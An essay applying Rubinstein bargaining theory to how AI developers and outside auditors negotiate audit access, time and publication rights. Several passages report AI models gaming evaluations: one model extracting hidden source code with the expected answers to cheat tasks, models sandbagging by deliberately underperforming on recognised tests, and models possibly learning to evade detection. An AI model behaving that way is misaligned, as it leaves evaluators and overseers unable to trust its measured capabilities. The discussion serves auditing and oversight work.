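# Rubinstein bargaining and the terms of pre-deployment audit access when developers are under pressure to release

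## What do developers and outside auditors negotiate before a model is released?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before releasing one, a developer may allow a pre-deployment audit, in which an outside auditor tests the model for dangerous abilities or checks the developer's claims about its safety. A private agreement between the two, often reached while the developer is preparing a launch, mostly determines how much the auditor sees, for how long, and what it may tell the public afterwards.

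Economists have a standard model of such talks. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 version, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each loses something with every round that passes without a deal. The side that loses less by waiting gets more. Applied to audits, the model predicts that the auditor will get the better terms if delay hurts the developer more.

The loose sense of "audit", which covers any outside testing or review before release, fits current practice better than the strict one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for rigorous checking of a developer's claims and practices "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside testing still falls short of that. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), auditors typically send prompts to a version of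 the model through an API (a programming interface) and study its responses.

### Who the auditors are, and why a developer lets them in

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access that they supply. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Irregular, a security firm, tests models' hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report written with Google's support. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards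 and Innovation, has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers.

Outside auditors need the developer to give them access to an unreleased model, whereas anyone can test one that is already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations up to September 2026, twelve of which METR did in partnership with a developer. The other three, done without company involvement, covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.

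Most of the reasons on record for developers to agree to outside audits come from developers themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's own body, gives three: outsiders can confirm that the developer's tests were sound, study the same question with different methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds public trust and describes a case where outside review was useful. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI trained versions of it to be dangerous, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers commented on the method, and OpenAI changed it.

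An audit can also clear a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that auditors with enough time and context are less likely to overstate a danger or miss one.

Developers must also weigh real risks in granting access. The model and the methods behind it are among a developer's most valuable property, and Hurel and colleagues describe developers who restrict access for fear of leaks, theft and reverse engineering. An auditor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Accidents are also a risk. OpenAI reported that Irregular had misconfigured a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and models under test reached the public network. Auditors try to ease these concerns with their own rules. At METR, only the researchers directly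 involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename (METR, 2026).

### The terms

Developers and outside auditors mainly negotiate access, time and the auditors' right to speak publicly about their findings. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Payment is seldom the main disagreement. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on what they find.

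Depth of access covers both the model and the developer's knowledge of it. Access to the model is commonly described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some access to the internals, which may mean seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or word-fragment, or fine-tuning the model (training it further on data the auditor chooses). White-box access adds the rest of the internals, including the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

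Information about the model also comes in degrees. Charnock and colleagues sort it into training data, deployment settings, the developer's internal test results, and safeguards. For the test results, a developer might give a yes-or-no assurance, describe how it ran the tests, or hand over full reports and transcripts. METR has received information near both ends of that range. OpenAI once attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, without sharing those results. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026).

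To make such arrangements comparable, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels.

Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with minimal information, but it does include versions of the model without safety training and the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. METR had roughly this level of access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and it was enough to catch the model cheating. In one software task, METR (2026) reports, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model cheated so much that METR's main measurement, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, became unreliable. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR also said that this kind of testing cannot settle whether a later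 model that misbehaves less has improved or has learned to avoid detection. Answering that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Access Level 2 (AL2) gives auditors grey-box access and substantial information. Suppose a model gives the correct short answer to a dangerous question once in a thousand attempts. An auditor who asks a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities can see the one-in-a-thousand chance directly. This matters for a product that millions of people will query. Fine-tuning also helps auditors by drawing out abilities that safety training had suppressed.

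Access Level 3 (AL3) is white-box access with comprehensive information. Its best use may be detecting sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. An auditor who sees only the outputs can't distinguish such a model from one that is unable to answer correctly. With access to activations, the auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state as input. The probe may tell the two apart, though the evidence is not conclusive. Researchers have shown the advantages of white-box testing on open models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside auditor who had tried it on a closed one.

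Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2 access. But the levels are not yet defined consistently. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put the raw chain of thought in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1. A developer and an auditor who sign an agreement for "AL1 access" could therefore understand it quite differently.

The two sides also negotiate the evaluation window, the number of working days the auditor has before release. In one to three weeks, an auditor can run its existing tests and find the obvious problems. With more time, it can write new tests for the model, and debug and re-run any tests that failed. Debugging matters because a model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the test was set up wrong, and a hurried auditor may have to guess which.

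A longer window ties up the developer's staff who supervise the audit and may delay the release. It also creates a problem for both sides, because developers keep adjusting a model until launch, and the audited version can differ quite a bit from the one that ships. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that auditors were getting days rather than weeks.

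The value of each term depends on the others. Extensive internal documents are of little use to an auditor who has no time to read them. Deeper model access can make up for some missing days, because an auditor who sees probabilities needs fewer queries to reach a reliable estimate. A developer can therefore be generous on one term and offset much of the benefit by restricting another, which is a good reason to be wary of judging any deal by a single number.

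Publication comes last and may be the most sensitive term. In their paper on embedded assessments, in which auditors work inside the company with access like an employee's, Charnock and colleagues list the options as no disclosure, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. The developer may also have a right to redact, and the scope of that right matters a great deal. It is very broad in the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published. An auditor's results from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the auditor needs written approval before publishing them.

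The terms of an audit can include the developer's right to approve what the auditor publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But METR also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not consider the evaluation "robust formal oversight".

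### What each side stands to gain

In bargaining theory, the surplus is what two sides gain together from an agreement, compared with having none. Knowing how it is divided makes it easier to say who did well out of a deal. Suppose Ana has a bicycle that is worth $100 to her, and Ben would pay up to $160 for it. If they trade, the surplus is $60, because Ben values the bicycle $60 more than Ana does. The price divides the surplus but doesn't change its size. At $120, Ana gains $20 and Ben gains $40.

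Each person's disagreement payoff is what they have without a deal. Ana's is a bicycle worth $100 to her, and Ben's is zero, since he has gained nothing and spent nothing. Suppose Ana has bought a new bicycle and the old one is worth only $20 to her. The surplus grows to $140, but Ana's bargaining position is weaker, because she would now be better off accepting $30 than keeping the old bicycle.

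An audit helps the developer learn of faults before its customers do and gives outsiders some reason to believe its safety claims. The auditor gets evidence it could not otherwise get. Without a deal, it has to wait and test the public version, where safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits can keep the sample of answers too small. The developer's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets without a deal, depends on whether it can still release the model. If it can't, it loses the whole value of the launch. Otherwise it loses only the difference in value between an audited launch and an unaudited one, which could be a small fraction of that.

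The bicycle is a simpler case in one respect, because every extra dollar for Ana is a dollar less for Ben. A deeper audit can leave both sides better off, at least until the risk of leaks and the cost of delay outweigh what the developer learns. Outsiders can't easily tell where that point lies. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers often accept audits the law does not require. A voluntary audit is evidence that the developer gained from the terms it accepted, but little evidence that it would gain from granting more access, so their inference that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh its costs seems too quick.

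Auditors have typically had API access for a few days or weeks and, at OpenAI at least, a contract that lets the developer decide what they may publish about an unreleased model. These terms are less generous than we would expect if the side in a hurry concedes. A developer with a finished model loses sales every week it waits, and a rival may launch first, while a non-profit auditor has no product to release and loses far less from a delay. A developer racing to release should therefore offer deep access, freedom to publish and perhaps a long testing window in order to settle quickly, although a long window would itself delay the release.

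## How does the alternating-offers model divide a gain between two parties?

The idea that the side in a hurry concedes is old, but economists long had no proof of it. Most thought that what there is to divide and what each side has without a deal could not settle who gets what, which also depended on a vague quality called bargaining ability. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, left this to psychology, according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989).

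To explain how two parties divide a gain, John Nash replaced bargaining ability with attitudes to risk in 1950. Rubinstein's 1982 paper, "Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model", used time instead. The economist John Cross had already argued that time should matter, because people who don't care when they agree have no reason to agree at all.

### The rules

Ana and Ben gain $60 between them if Ana sells Ben her bicycle. The model treats this gain as a pie of size 1. Ana proposes a division. If Ben accepts, the game ends. If he refuses, he makes a proposal in the next round, which Ana can accept or refuse. They can keep taking turns indefinitely, and neither is bound by earlier offers. If they never agree, both get nothing. Each cares only about how large their share is and when they get it, and each fully knows the other's preferences.

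The discount factor measures how much value a party loses by waiting. If Ana's discount factor is 0.9, a dollar that arrives one round late is worth 90 cents to her now, and a dollar two rounds late is worth 81 cents. A lower discount factor means more impatience. A firm that loses a lot of business each week it waits has a low discount factor, however calm its managers are.

The economist Ingolf Ståhl had studied alternating offers since the late 1960s, working backwards from a last round or from a point at which one side was bound to give in. Rubinstein's game has neither, so he needed another method.

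The right to make a counter-offer is essential to getting a share of the gain. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes, consider a game in which only one side makes offers. If both sides are impatient, the side making the offers gets the entire pie, however impatient it is. Suppose Ana makes all the offers and the most Ben can ever hope for is half the pie. He will then accept anything slightly better than getting half the pie one round later, which, because he is impatient, is worth less to him than half the pie now. So Ana never needs to give him half. The same argument rules out any other positive amount, so Ben gets nothing. Being more patient would not help Ben, because waiting only brings another of Ana's offers.

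### Empty threats

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side would do better by changing its own strategy alone. In this game, that requirement rules out almost no division of the pie. Suppose Ben plans to refuse anything under 90 per cent and to demand 90 per cent whenever it is his turn, while Ana plans always to offer him 90 per cent and to accept 10. Ana can't improve on her plan, because Ben would refuse a lower offer, and Ben has no reason to change his plan given hers. The two plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the same argument works for any other split.

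Ben's threat is not credible. Suppose Ana offers him 85 per cent anyway. He plans to refuse, but the most he can then expect is 90 per cent one round later. If his discount factor is 0.9, that is worth only 81 per cent now, so he would do better to accept the 85 per cent.

Reinhard Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium rules out plans of this kind by requiring each side's strategy to be the best it can do at every point of the game, including points neither side expects to reach. Either side can announce a final offer, but Binmore and colleagues argue that the other can dismiss the announcement unless the side making it would want to go through with it. They doubt that bargainers can often bind themselves to hold out, and the analysis below does not apply when one can.

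### The solution

Suppose that on their turns, Ana always proposes to keep a share x and Ben always proposes to keep a share y. Ana's discount factor is d1 and Ben's is d2.

When Ben considers an offer from Ana, his alternative is to wait one round and get y, which is worth d2·y to him now. He will therefore accept d2·y and refuse anything less. Ana has no reason to offer more than that, so she keeps

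x = 1 − d2·y

Ben reasons about Ana in the same way. She will accept whatever waiting is worth to her, which is d1·x, so he keeps

y = 1 − d1·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

This fraction is the share that goes to whoever makes the first offer, here Ana. Its numerator is the part of the pie's value that Ben loses by waiting one round, so the more he loses, the more Ana gets.

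Neither of them gains by departing from this. If Ana asks for more than x, Ben refuses and offers her d1·x a round later. That is worth d1·d1·x to her now, which is less than x. If Ben refuses Ana's offer, he gets y a round later, which is worth exactly what he turned down. Battigalli (2023) points out in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers* that it is enough to check single departures like these, because if none of them succeeds, no more elaborate plan can.

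Ana and Ben agree in the first round, because Ana knows the smallest share that Ben will accept and would rather give it to him now than wait for his counter-offer. The later rounds never take place, but what would happen in them determines the split. Real negotiations often do take many rounds, and then at least one of the model's assumptions must be false, probably the assumption that each side knows the other's preferences.

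### Could another split be an equilibrium too?

The calculation assumed that Ana and Ben make the same proposals whatever has happened before. Rubinstein proved that they can't support any other split even with plans that depend on earlier rounds, such as Ben punishing a stingy offer by demanding more for the next ten rounds. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a simpler proof in 1984, and Binmore and colleagues use a version of it.

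The method is to look at the best and worst cases across all possible subgame perfect equilibria. Let m1 be the least Ana gets in any of them when she makes the first offer, and let M2 be the most Ben gets in any of them when he does.

If Ben refuses Ana's first offer, he becomes the proposer and can't hope for more than M2. That is worth d2·M2 to him now, so he must accept anything above it. Ana can therefore be sure of getting very nearly 1 − d2·M2, which means that

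m1 ≥ 1 − d2·M2

Now let Ben go first. If Ana refuses, she becomes the proposer and gets at least m1, so Ben has to leave her at least d1·m1. Hence

M2 ≤ 1 − d1·m1

Together these give m1 ≥ 1 − d2·(1 − d1·m1), which rearranges to m1 ≥ (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2). The right-hand side is x, so Ana never gets less than x in any equilibrium. The same argument with best and worst exchanged shows that she never gets more than x, so every equilibrium gives her exactly x.

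The proof assumes that the two sides can divide the gain as finely as they like. If they must divide a dollar in whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium again. A round of waiting costs each of them less than a cent, so a threat to hold out for one more cent becomes credible. Binmore and colleagues think this seldom matters, since people usually count money more finely than time. It might matter more for audits, because evaluation windows are set in whole days and there are only so many ways to write a publication clause.

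### What patience is worth

Let Ana and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.9, and let Ana make the first offer. Her share is 0.1 divided by 0.19, or about 52.6 per cent. She gains $31.58 of the $60 and Ben gains $28.42, so the price of the bicycle is $131.58. Had Ben gone first, he would have had the $31.58. The difference, a little over $3, is the first-mover advantage. Here are Ana's gains for this and some other pairs of discount factors:

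| Ana's discount factor | Ben's discount factor | Ana's gain if she goes first | Ana's gain if Ben goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $31.58 | $28.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | $30.15 | $29.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | $40.27 | $39.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $42.86 | $38.57 |

When both discount factors rise to 0.99, the first-mover advantage falls to 30 cents. Ben loses little by refusing and waiting a round, so Ana can't offer him much less than he would get in the next round.

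In the third row, Ana gets about two thirds of the pie, whoever starts, even though Ben seems only slightly more impatient. After one round's delay, she keeps 99 per cent of the deal's value and he keeps 98 per cent. The split depends on the ratio of their losses, and Ben loses twice as much as Ana each round. It can therefore be very unequal even when neither of them is in a great hurry.

Rubinstein's paper also covers the case in which each side loses a fixed sum per round, which makes the division much more extreme. Suppose each round costs Ana $1 and Ben $2. If Ana makes the first offer, she gets the whole $60. If Ben does, he gets $1. This happens because Ana can offer Ben $2 less than he would get by waiting, while Ben can offer Ana only $1 less. Every two rounds that they look ahead move another dollar from Ben to Ana, until Ben has nothing left to give up. When the costs are exactly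 equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them, if the cost is small enough, the two sides refuse offers before they settle. The division therefore depends both on which side loses more by waiting and on whether delay costs each side a fraction of what it stands to gain or a flat amount.

### Shorter rounds and the Nash solution

Most negotiators can reply to an offer within a day or an hour, so a model with long rounds gives too much weight to who makes the first offer. To study shorter rounds, we can express each discount factor using a discount rate, the speed at which a deal loses value over time. If Ana's rate is r1, Ben's is r2, and each round lasts for a time t, their discount factors are e^(−r1·t) and e^(−r2·t).

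When t is small, 1 − d2 is very close to r2·t, and 1 − d1·d2 is very close to (r1 + r2)·t. The t cancels, and Ana's share approaches

r2 / (r1 + r2)

The advantage of going first shrinks as rounds get shorter. With the discount factors in the last row of the table, Ana gets 71.4 per cent of the pie if she starts and 64.3 per cent if Ben does. If rounds are half as long, those shares become 69.7 and 66.1 per cent. In the limit, as the length of a round approaches zero, Ana gets 67.9 per cent whoever starts.

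The split then depends only on the ratio of the two discount rates. Ana gets two thirds of the gain if her rate is 1 per cent a day and Ben's is 2 per cent, and she gets the same share if the rates are 10 and 20 per cent. Pressure that makes both sides ten times as impatient therefore does not change the split.

The limit connects Rubinstein's model with Nash's work of 1950. Nash listed properties that a reasonable division ought to have, without modelling the offers, and showed that only the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs has them all. For Ana and Ben, if each values every extra dollar equally, that division is $30 each, since 30 times 30 is 900, while a split of $40 and $20 gives 800.

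Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study two games of alternating offers. The bargainers settle in the first because they are impatient, and in the second because the talks might break down after a refusal. A 10 per cent chance of a breakdown that leaves both with nothing works like a discount factor of 0.9 for each. Each game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, and as the pressure to settle in any one round becomes negligible, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. If the discount rates differ, the product must be weighted, with Ana's gain raised to the power r2/(r1 + r2) and Ben's to the power r1/(r1 + r2). The split that maximises this weighted product is the one in the formula above.

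Because of this result, economists can often work with the product instead of the individual offers. The product also covers cases where a party doesn't value a gain in proportion to its size. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same discount rate. Ana's satisfaction grows in proportion to her money, but Ben's grows only with the square root of his, so he needs four times as much money to be twice as satisfied. The product of their satisfactions is greatest when Ana gets two thirds. In this model, Ben's diminishing satisfaction reduces his share to one third, just as having twice Ana's discount rate would if he valued every dollar equally.

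### How people play the game

Economists began to test the model in laboratories soon after Rubinstein published it, and patience often failed to help.

Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal (1990), in *Two-person bargaining behavior in fixed discounting factors games with infinite horizon*, had pairs of people divide 60 Israeli shekels by alternating offers, with no fixed last round. Each refusal multiplied the money's value to each player by that player's discount factor. Zwick and Mak describe three conditions in *Gaming with Fairness*, a review of such experiments. The model predicts that the first mover will get 91 per cent when the first mover's discount factor is 0.9 and the other player's is 0.5, 60 per cent when both are 0.67, and 18 per cent when the first mover's is 0.5 and the other player's is 0.9.

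The averages were far from these figures and in the opposite order. First movers did best when they were the impatient side. A second experiment, in which the amount being divided shrank much faster, also contradicted the model. A rule that gave both players equal amounts of money fitted the results far better.

That rule may also help explain the reversed order. Suppose the players settle in the second round, after the pie has lost 10 per cent of its value to one player and 50 per cent to the other. To receive equal money, they must give the impatient player about 64 per cent of the nominal pie, so that player appears to have won.

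Some players also made offers that no one interested only in money would make. If a player with a discount factor of 0.5 refuses 40 per cent of the pie and then asks for 60 per cent, the 60 per cent is worth only 30 per cent of the original pie, even if the other side agrees at once. Ochs and Roth (1989) found many such counter-offers in games with a small, fixed number of rounds, and the same pattern in data from earlier experiments. Changing the discount factors did not change the agreements in the way the theory predicts. Ochs and Roth concluded that bargainers care about something besides money. This could simply be a dislike of being treated unfairly, without any wish to treat the other side fairly. A proposer who expects that dislike in others has a selfish reason to be generous.

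Fairness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the theory does better in the version with fixed costs, where its predictions are even more lopsided. Zwick and Mak describe a companion experiment by Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal in which two players divided 30 shekels, and each round cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. As players gained experience, the one with the lower cost generally got nearly everything, as the theory predicts.

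Zwick and Mak suggest that people insist on fairness less when it costs them more money. This seems to fit the difference between the two kinds of game well. When the pie shrinks by a percentage, someone who refuses an insulting offer gives up very little because the offer was so small. When each refusal costs a fixed 2.5 shekels, the cost is the same however bad the offer was, and a player who keeps refusing can end up losing money.

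The fixed-cost result is fragile. Weg and Zwick (1994) had people divide $20, with costs of $2.00 and $0.10 a round, and gave some of them the option of quitting. A player who quit got nothing and still owed the costs so far, so the threat to quit was empty in Selten's sense and in theory should have made no difference. By the third time players with the low cost went first, they got at least 80 per cent of the money in 59 per cent of the games without the option and in none of the games with it. The threat worked even though high-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

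Ken Binmore and his colleagues have long argued that people who meet an unfamiliar game in a laboratory start with a fairness norm from ordinary life, such as equal division, and drop it if it keeps losing them money. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson tested this with unequal discount factors in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (2007), and *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes how they did it.

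Player I lost two units for each extra unit player II gained, so the fair deal, 4 for each player, was far from the efficient-looking one, 8 for player I and 2 for player II. With discount factors of 0.9 for player I and 0.8 for player II, the Rubinstein solution is 8 and 2. If the players swap discount factors, it is 4 and 4. After each refusal, a random draw chose who would make the next offer, which does not change the theory in any important way. Everyone first played 8 practice games against a computer, designed to accustom them to one of the two outcomes, and then 16 games against other people.

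Players who had practised towards 8 and 2 moved steadily towards the game's solution when it was 4 and 4, but those who had practised towards 4 and 4 hardly moved when the solution was 8 and 2. When players had practised towards 8 and 2 and the solution was also 8 and 2, agreements stayed at around 7 and 2.5.

The players learned, but unevenly. They moved most clearly towards Rubinstein's prediction in a game where it was also the equal split, so that movement is poor evidence for the effect of patience alone. The experimenters could predict fairly well whether the next opening offer would rise or fall by assuming that players respond to recent agreements. To predict the size of the change, they had to add a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

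Binmore and Swierzbinski still don't accept that players have a fixed taste for fairness, because behaviour depended so much on practice, role and experience. They offer a modified model in which some players begin by insisting on a fair deal and may give up after a refusal. The model reproduces much of the pattern, but they had not thought of these equilibria when they designed the experiment, and they chose different settings for different treatments. They also suggest that learning might be too slow to see in experiments. In a computer simulation of a one-offer game over $40, a population of trial-and-error learners took some 5,000 periods to move far from a split of $7 and $33, while experimenters commonly regard about ten periods as plenty.

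None of these experiments made players wait for their money. The pie shrank only on paper, and everyone was paid at the end of the session, so a player who ignored the discount factors may have been bad at arithmetic rather than indifferent to delay. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) used real delays. The bargaining took place in one sitting, but each refusal put off one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. The delays were assigned at random, and both players knew them. After every refusal there was also a 25 per cent chance that the game would end.

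Players with the shorter delay got better terms, as the theory predicts, but their average advantage was less than 3.5 per cent of the pie, and about half the opening proposals were equal splits. The advantage also seemed to depend on the possibility of being paid immediately. When Kim and colleagues delayed everyone's first possible payment by a week, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. A constant discount factor can't explain that, since an extra week for both players should leave the split unchanged. People seem to mind a delay from today to next week much more than a delay from next week to the week after.

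Kim and colleagues also measured how patient some of the players were in ordinary life, and found almost no significant relation to how they bargained. In an earlier experiment, Paola Manzini told proposers their opponents' measured discount factors, and the proposers largely ignored this information. Patience visibly affected bargaining only when the experimenters created a difference in patience themselves and made it clear to both players.

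## What does the model predict when the developer is in the greater hurry?

Economists have applied alternating offers to wage talks, trade agreements and lawsuits, as Heller notes in the tutorial *Rubinstein's alternating-offers bargaining game* (2026), but apparently not to the terms of AI audits. The closest published work, *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), is about a developer that has built a general-purpose model and another that adapts it to a specialist field, who bargain over how to divide the revenue. The discount factors in the application to audits below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much developers and auditors lose by waiting.

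### The evaluation window as a pie

Suppose a developer and an auditor have agreed on everything about an audit except the length of the evaluation window. The auditor sees no point in fewer than 5 working days, and the developer would accept at most 20. The 15 days in between are the pie. If the two sides settle on 11 days, the auditor gets 6 of the 15 and the developer keeps 9. The 5-day and 20-day limits correspond to the $100 and $160 in the sale of Ana's bicycle.

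Both figures have some basis in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the upper figure as a minimum, so a real dispute could run well past 20.

The model also assumes that the developer can't release without a deal, that there is only one auditor, and that each side knows the other's payoffs and impatience. The European Commission comes close to imposing the first condition on developers that have signed the code, because they must have qualified outsiders evaluate a new model. But it makes exceptions for models no riskier than an earlier one that was accepted, and for developers that searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

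The final assumption is that every disputed day is worth the same, both to the auditor that gains it and to the developer that gives it up. A 5-day window is then no better for the auditor than no deal, and a 20-day window is no better for the developer. The latter is a strange assumption when the developer can't release without a deal, and relaxing it changes the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose each round of offers takes a week, and each week without agreement reduces the deal's remaining value by 10 per cent for the developer and 2 per cent for the auditor. After four weeks, the deal is worth 66 per cent of its original value to the developer and 92 per cent to the auditor.

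If the developer makes the first offer, the formula for the first mover's share gives it

(1 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.02 / 0.118

or about 17 per cent of the disputed range. The auditor gets the other 83 per cent. That is 12.5 days on top of the minimum of 5, so the window is about 17.5 days. If the auditor makes the first offer, it gets 0.10 / 0.118, or 85 per cent, and the window is about 17.7 days.

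Each of these offers gives the other side exactly what it could get by waiting. If the auditor refused 17.5 days and got 17.7 a week later, it would win 12.7 of the disputed days instead of 12.5, but the delay would reduce their value by 2 per cent, which cancels the gain. If the developer agreed to 17.7 days, it would keep 2.3 of the disputed days. If it refused, it could keep 2.5 a week later, but the delay would reduce their value by 10 per cent, making them worth the same as 2.3 days now.

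The window depends on the two discount factors as follows:

| Developer's discount factor | Auditor's discount factor | Window if the developer offers first | Window if the auditor offers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 12.4 days | 12.6 days |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 15.7 days | 15.9 days |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 17.5 days | 17.7 days |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 18.6 days | 18.9 days |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 18.6 days | 18.8 days |
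| 0.90 | 0.95 | 14.8 days | 15.3 days |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 12.1 days | 12.9 days |

The auditor gains most of its advantage as soon as the developer is in a somewhat greater hurry. When the developer's weekly loss rises from 2 to 5 per cent, the auditor gains more than three days. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent adds only about one day.

An auditor can also lengthen the window by becoming more patient. Halving its own weekly loss from 2 per cent to 1 has about the same effect as doubling the developer's from 10 to 20. Heller makes the same point about unions, which bargain better when they have a strike fund. An auditor with savings and other work is in a similar position, while one that has hired staff for this audit and can't use them elsewhere might be nearly as impatient as the developer.

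As with Ana and Ben, the ratio of the two losses matters far more than their size. If the developer loses only 1 per cent a week and the auditor 0.2 per cent, the auditor still gets 83 per cent of the range.

Making the first offer is worth a quarter of a working day in the main example. With daily rounds and the same weekly losses, it is worth about 25 minutes of an eight-hour day.

### How much depends on the value of a day?

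The example probably understates what the auditor would get. If the launch loses 10 per cent of its value each week, and a 20-day window delays it by three weeks more than a 5-day window would, the longer window reduces the launch's value by about 27 per cent. A developer that can't release without a deal would much rather have the remaining 73 per cent than nothing.

With those values, the auditor gets all 20 days if it makes the first offer and 19.7 if the developer does. If the developer refuses 20 days, it loses a week, so it would have to shorten testing by more than five days to come out ahead. The auditor loses only 2 per cent by waiting a week and has no reason to give up that many days.

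The result is similar if each side loses a fixed amount for every week of delay. Suppose the auditor's weekly loss is equivalent to half a day of testing and the developer's is larger. The window is then 20 days if the auditor makes the first offer and 19.5 if the developer does.

The auditor gets a shorter window if its first days are the most useful, as they may be, because that is when it finds the obvious problems. If the value of testing grows only with the square root of the days won, and the sides exchange offers quickly, the window falls from 17.6 days to about 15.8. It isn't clear that real audits are like this, because the last few days of a 20-day window could be worth more than the ones before them if they make new tests possible.

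### Several terms at once

Developers and auditors also bargain over depth of access and publication, and they may rank these terms differently. A developer racing a rival might care most about the length of the audit window, while an auditor that exists to inform the public might care most about what it can publish.

Suppose the developer and auditor are bargaining over both the window and publication. The window still runs from 5 to 20 days, and publication runs from a complete veto for the developer to complete freedom for the auditor. Each side divides 100 points between the two terms according to how much it cares about getting its way on each. The developer puts 70 on the window and 30 on publication, and the auditor does the reverse. The discount factors are still 0.90 and 0.98, and the developer makes the first offer.

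If the auditor and the developer settle each term separately, the auditor gets 83 per cent of both, which gives it 83 points and leaves the developer with 17. They could both do at least as well by trading. For each point the auditor gains on publication, the developer loses less than half a point, whereas for each point the auditor gains on the window, the developer loses more than two. The developer should therefore concede publication completely before it gives up any days.

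Alternating offers over the whole package lead to such a deal, in which the auditor gets complete freedom to publish and a window of 11.5 days. The auditor still has 83 points, but the developer now has 40.

Here the developer gets the whole benefit of the trade, even though it is the weaker side. The auditor gets 83 points with or without the trade because it is patient, and trading lets the developer provide those points while giving up fewer of its own. If both discount factors were 0.98, both sides would benefit, each getting about 70 points instead of 50.

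With the same discount factors, the model predicts a window of 17.5 days when the terms are separate and 11.5 days when the sides can trade one term for another. A window that looks short may therefore be part of a deal that favours the auditor, but judging that requires knowing what else the auditor got.

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, prove that neither side does worse under a package deal than when it settles the same issues separately. The side making an offer first concedes on the issues where it loses least for each unit the other side gains. In one three-issue example, combining all the issues in one package raises the first mover's total from 3.75 to 5.125 and leaves the other side's at 0.875. The proof assumes a fixed last round and the same discount factor for both sides, so it doesn't show who benefits when one side is in a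 greater hurry.

The points also assume that the value of one term doesn't depend on the others, though in an audit it often does. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can replace one resource with another. They trained small neural networks to carry out an audit, varying each network's size, the number of queries it could use and how much of the audited model it could see, and then looked for combinations that gave equally accurate results.

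How well queries and computing power could substitute for access to a model's internals depended heavily on what the auditor was looking for. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. To detect lies by language models, the auditor needed access to one layer of the model's internal activity, and extra queries and computing power helped modestly.

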